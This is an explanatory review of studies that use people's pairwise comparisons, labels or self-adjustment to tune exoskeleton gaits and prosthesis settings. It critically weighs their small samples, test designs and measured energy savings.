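Atalante, an exoskeleton for people with impaired legs, moves the wearer's legs itself, so the wearer's preference concerns the whole gait. In 2019 Tucker and colleagues tested the CoSpar algorithm on three able-bodied people wearing Atalante. CoSpar adjusted only the step length, choosing from 15 values between 8 and 18 cm. Each person tried 20 gaits and compared each one with the gait before it. They could also ask for a longer or shorter step, which CoSpar recorded as a preference for the suggested gait over the one they had just tried.

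CoSpar chooses the next gait by drawing one reward function at random from its belief and taking the gait that scores highest under that function. It therefore often tries gaits that are probably good and occasionally tries uncertain ones. This spares the user many of the mediocre gaits that information gain tends to select, but the system learns less about the gaits it avoids.

Afterwards, each person walked with the gaits that CoSpar rated highest, average and lowest, in random order, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three people's rankings matched CoSpar's. If they had ranked the gaits at random, the chance of all three matching would have been 1 in 216. One participant then repeated the experiment with two parameters at a time, first step length and duration, then step length and width, and the rankings agreed again. CoSpar could evidently tell good gaits from bad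 ones, but the test is little evidence that it could tell apart gaits closer in quality, because people should find it fairly easy to tell the best gait from the worst.

CoSpar also re-estimates the person's preference for every possible gait after each answer, which becomes impractical with more parameters. Ten values for each of six parameters would give a million gaits. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) solved this with LineCoSpar. In each round, LineCoSpar considers only the gaits the person has already tried and those on a line drawn in a random direction through the gait currently estimated to be best.

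Six able-bodied people who had never used an exoskeleton each tried 30 gaits in about an hour. The LineCoSpar algorithm adjusted the length, duration, width and height of their steps and two pelvis angles. The participants then compared the learned gait with four random ones, without knowing that the learning phase had ended. Four people preferred the learned gait every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one only once.

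In total, the learned gait won 20 of 24 comparisons, or 83%. If everyone had an 83% chance of choosing it in each comparison, only about one person in 60 would choose it as rarely as one participant did. The method may therefore have failed for that participant, which the overall figure does not show.

The learned step lengths ranged from 8.4 to 17.7 cm, almost the whole range the system allowed, so a single standard step length would probably have suited some participants badly. The researchers also looked for a physical measure that could explain everyone's choices. A measure that favours keeping the body's weight over the supporting foot matched all of one participant's choices but only half of another's. A measure that favours more dynamic walking matched all of the second participant's choices but only one in eight of the first's. Optimising either measure would therefore have produced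 the wrong gait for one of them.

The third Atalante trial, reported in *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020), aimed to map a person's preferences over all tolerable gaits, not just find the best one. The algorithm chose gaits by information gain. People compared each gait with the previous one and also labelled it "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good". A choice among four labels carries up to 2 bits of information, twice the maximum for a comparison. The labels also identified gaits to avoid, since "very bad" meant that the person never wanted to repeat the gait.

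Three non-disabled people each tried 30 of 1,750 gaits, which differed in four parameters, and then labelled ten more as a test. Most of the system's predictions were within one category of the person's label. However, the researchers left out gaits they expected to be very bad, and a program that always predicted "neutral" would also have been within one category unless someone labelled a gait "very bad".

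The resulting maps showed that all three people disliked the smallest pelvis angles but disagreed about step length and duration. Step duration and sideways pelvis tilt mattered most to the two experienced users, while forward pelvis tilt mattered most to the beginner. The trial had only one beginner, so it cannot show whether this difference came from experience or personal taste.

### Tuning a push at the hip or ankle

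Other exoskeletons add torque, or turning force, to the wearer's own movement, and the system has to learn how hard to push and when. In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons*, Lee, Shetty and colleagues (2023) tuned four parameters that control this force and timing. They trained a neural network on users' choices from an earlier study, according to the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*. An evolutionary algorithm generated variations on the settings those users had liked, the network ranked them, and the new wearer compared each recommended setting with their previous choice. The study did not measure whether the preferred settings saved energy.

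*Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* relied only on the new wearer's answers. The six features of each assistance pattern were the strength of the push, the time of its peak and how long it took to build up, for moving the thigh backwards and for moving it forwards. Eight healthy people each made 12 comparisons, walking for 20 seconds with one pattern, 5 seconds without assistance and 20 seconds with the other. This took nine minutes of walking, not counting the time for answers. The researchers kept the trials short so that people would not get tired or forget the first option.

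After a rest, the participants compared their learned pattern with altered versions. The researchers changed the peak torques by 2 newton metres and the timings by 7% of the gait cycle, which runs from one heel strike to the next with the same foot. Most people chose the original, but the test failed for four of the eight when the researchers changed how long the torque took to build up.

These changes were large, covering about two-thirds or more of the available range. The system could vary each torque by only 3 newton metres and each timing by only 10% of the cycle. The paper suggests that people care less about the build-up if the peak has the right strength and timing. If so, the system could drop two of its six features and use its few questions to learn the other four. But the system may instead have learned the wrong build-up times, and this test cannot distinguish the two explanations.

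All eight people ended up with a backward push that peaked early, on average at 10.9% of the gait cycle. The system allowed no peak earlier than 10%, so some people may have wanted an earlier one. Because the reward was linear, the system would also tend to move someone whose favourite was in the middle of the range towards an extreme.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, used a Gaussian process instead, which avoids this problem. Their system also tuned six parameters of a hip exoskeleton. It picks settings with the highest value of

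predicted reward + √β × uncertainty

where β (not the rationality coefficient here) controls how much the system favours settings it knows little about. One setting in each pair uses a larger β to explore, and the other uses a smaller β to stay closer to what already seems good. The system draws 90% of its candidates from around the settings it rates highly and the rest from the whole allowed range.

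Five healthy people answered 20 questions at each of three walking speeds. Liu and colleagues list 50 questions for the ankle method of Lee and colleagues, which also needed other users' data. A session took about 21 minutes, including a short test at the end. In the tests, people chose the learned setting over a random one 90.7% of the time. They chose the random setting more often when it resembled the learned one, as expected. The result is good evidence that the system finds settings people like, but the fixed timing in the earlier example did almost as well without asking users any questions.

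The researchers also measured energy use from people's breathing, in two or three participants. The size of the saving depends on the comparison:

| Walking condition | Energy saved compared with wearing the device switched off | Energy saved compared with not wearing it |
|---|---|---|
| Treadmill, 0.6 m/s | 14.5% | 8.6% |
| Treadmill, 1.0 m/s | 14.6% | 9.3% |
| Treadmill, 1.4 m/s | 15.4% | 13.0% |
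| Outdoors, varying speed | 8.6% | 4.5% |

The abstract reports savings of 14.5 to 15.4% relative to "unassisted walking", which here means wearing the device without its assistance, though a reader could easily take it to mean walking without the device. Part of that saving therefore only offsets the effort of carrying a 3.8 kg machine. The last column is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to wear an exoskeleton.

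### Letting people set the device themselves

Healthy adults can also adjust an exoskeleton themselves, without answering any questions. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 people with no exoskeleton experience used a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton while they walked. They stopped when they felt they had found their preferred setting, which took 10.9 minutes on average and at most 16.2. A typical participant tried about 30 settings.

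With the chosen settings, people used 16.6% less energy than when they wore the exoskeleton without assistance. Schäfer and colleagues estimate a saving of 13.1% compared with not wearing it. Liu and colleagues found similar savings with sessions about twice as long, but they used a different exoskeleton with more parameters to tune.

Self-tuning seems to work about as well as answering comparisons, at least with four timings and healthy users. But people changed only one timing in 97.5% of their adjustments, and some never tried large parts of the range. If the assistance feels better only when two timings change together, someone who changes them one at a time may never discover this. Schäfer and colleagues therefore recommend that an algorithm guide the search, for example by proposing settings for the user to compare.

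Comparisons also produce a reward function, which can rank settings the person has never tried, while a thumbstick produces only one setting. This advantage matters less if the person can retune the device in ten minutes whenever their preference changes.

The results do not include a blind choice between people's final settings and other ones, so the main evidence that people had found their favourite is that they chose to stop. An earlier ankle-exoskeleton study is more convincing on this point because people who could not see the numbers repeatedly adjusted the strength and timing of the push and reliably returned to similar settings. In the announcement of that study (University of Michigan, 2022), senior author Elliott Rouse said the next step was to find out why people have these preferences and how the preferences affect their energy use.

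### When the learned setting came last

*Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* (Welker, Voloshina and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments using similar methods with people who had lost a leg below the knee. The participants walked on a treadmill with a motorised prosthetic foot. In most of the experiments, the system optimised for low energy use, but in one it learned from a participant's comparisons.

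This man tried each setting for 23 seconds and said whether it was better or worse than the one before. The system combined his answers into scores and used these to generate new settings. At the end, he compared the learned setting with a generic one and with the one the search had started from, and could switch between them freely. He ranked the starting point first, the generic setting second and the learned one last. He found the learned setting "too passive" and the starting point "just right".

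This was one run with one person, so it does not show that comparisons generally fail for prosthesis users. The result still illustrates why the choice of test matters. If the researchers had compared the learned setting only with random ones, it might have done better, and they would not have found out that the search had moved away from a better setting.

The researchers also tuned the prosthesis by conversation. Two participants described what they wanted while walking, and the researchers adjusted the settings until they were satisfied. The table shows the energy they then used, in watts per kilogram of body weight:

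| Setting | First participant | Second participant |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3.07 | 4.12 |
| Optimised for low energy use | 3.23 | 4.14 |
| Tuned by conversation | 3.50 | 4.36 |
| Their own everyday prosthesis | 3.40 | 3.67 |

Both participants used the most energy with the settings tuned by conversation, and these settings did not clearly feel better. When they tried the settings again without knowing which was which, the first participant said the one tuned by conversation was comfortable at the start but "didn't feel good later". The second said his had "definitely not enough push-off", although he had helped to choose it. He thought the setting optimised for low energy use had the perfect amount. Both comments suggest that a preference formed during tuning may not last until the next test.

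Welker and colleagues offer several reasons why prosthesis users might be harder to serve. They cannot feel the artificial ankle directly and have to judge it from the pressure at the socket and the movement of the knee and hip. They also fall more often, so they may care more about stability than about saving effort. Some had been trained to walk on a passive prosthesis and had used one for more than 20 years, so a few hours in a laboratory may be too little time to get used to a motorised one.

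### Does preference follow physical benefit?

People seem to avoid assistance that opposes their movement. In the trial with 12 comparisons, the researchers calculated the power the exoskeleton delivered by multiplying its torque by the hip's turning speed. The power is negative when the device pushes against the movement. Participants tended to choose patterns with less negative power relative to positive power. The researchers did not measure participants' energy use.

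The savings measured by Schäfer and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues come from comparing a preferred setting with no assistance, so they show that assistance helps but not that the preferred setting helps more than another would. Schäfer and colleagues tested directly whether the preferred setting helps more by moving each person's preferred timings earlier or later, one at a time, by up to 8% of a stride. The changes made no significant difference to the energy saved.

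The researchers suggest that people may prefer settings that still work when their walking varies a little. The differences in energy use may also have been too small to detect in 11 people, or might have been larger if several timings had changed at once. In any case, the people in this trial cannot have been choosing mainly by energy use, since it hardly differed between settings.

Liu and colleagues compared preferred settings with random ones in only two people. Average muscle activity was 19% higher with the random settings at one speed and 23% higher at another. Random settings can be much worse than a timing shifted by 8%, so the two results do not contradict each other. A reasonable reading is that people reject badly timed assistance but choose among acceptable settings for other reasons.

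Comfort, balance and a feeling of control are plausible reasons. Schäfer and colleagues measured the feeling of control with a short questionnaire, scored from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.80 without assistance to 0.49 with the setting people had chosen themselves, so even the assistance they preferred apparently made them feel that the machine was doing some of the walking for them.

Atalante does the walking for its wearer, and Tucker and colleagues found that the wearer's energy use did not indicate which gait they preferred. A system for such a device therefore has little choice but to rely on the wearer's answers. For a device that assists healthy walking, the designer has to decide whether comfort or energy matters more, because the setting a wearer prefers may not save the most energy. Rehabilitation requires a similar decision, because the most comfortable setting might leave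 the patient too little work.

### Who took part

The five comparison trials on Atalante and the hip exoskeletons involved at most 25 people, all of them able-bodied. A method that works for all three people in a trial could still fail for up to 63% of users, since a method with that failure rate would succeed three times in a row 5% of the time. A method that works for all eight people in a trial could still fail for up to 31%. So none of the trials can rule out that its method fails for a large minority of users.

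Healthy volunteers may have different preferences from patients, and recruiting more of them would not solve this problem. Atalante is meant for people with severe paralysis, some of whom cannot feel their legs. An able-bodied volunteer may reject a gait because of pressure on the shin that a patient without feeling in their legs would not notice, or tolerate a wobble that would frighten a patient who could not catch themselves. Li and colleagues say that firm conclusions about gait preferences require trials with patients who have paraplegia. The prosthesis study is the only one of these that included people with a physical impairment, and it had the worst results.

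### Long-term use and good defaults

The comparison trials mostly tested the learned preferences in the same session. Liu and colleagues ran their procedure twice at each speed but report the resulting settings as averages, without saying how closely the two runs agreed. No trial sent people home with the device and retested their preferences a month later.

Beginners' preferences are particularly likely to change. In one study that Schäfer and colleagues cite, practice kept bringing significant energy savings until people had walked for about 109 minutes, spread over several days. The 12-comparison trial gave people only ten minutes to get used to the exoskeleton. In the earlier self-tuning study at the ankle, new users came to prefer stronger assistance as the experiment went on, and experienced users preferred stronger assistance than beginners did. A system that learns a user's preferred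 setting on the first day may therefore have to relearn it after a week.

Asking many questions might even slow the user's adaptation. *Lower limb biomechanics of fully trained exoskeleton users* draws on an experiment in which 15 people learned to walk with ankle exoskeletons. The ten who trained with a fixed or moderately varying setting adapted fully, but the five who trained with more variation did not. A series of comparisons keeps changing the setting, so it may be better to let people practise with one reasonable setting before asking about their preferences.

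None of the exoskeleton trials asked people to choose between their learned setting and a good default, such as the average of other users' favourites, though that would be the right test. In the trial by Schäfer and colleagues, preferred timings differed between people by up to 22.5% of a stride, but for each timing the middle half of participants spanned only about 5 to 10%. A device fixed at the average timings would probably have differed from most people's choice by no more than 8% of a stride on any one timing, and changes of that size had no significant effect on energy use. The average timings might still have felt worse, but nobody tested this.

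The evidence that personal settings can beat a default is better for energy use. In *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) tuned ankle exoskeletons for ten people during an hour of outdoor walking. Their program also learned from pairs of settings, but it predicted from ankle movement which setting used less energy rather than asking the wearer. With the personalised settings, people walked 9% faster than in normal shoes and used 17% less energy over the same distance, roughly twice the benefit of a generic setting. The researchers note that the generic setting might have done better if they had based it on outdoor walking instead of treadmill tests.

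A similar test for preference would be simple to run. Each person would try their own learned setting, the average setting and one learned for somebody else, without knowing which was which, then repeat the test a few weeks later. If 70% of people preferred their own setting to the average one, a trial would need about 50 participants to have a good chance of detecting it. That is about six times as many as took part in the 12-comparison trial.
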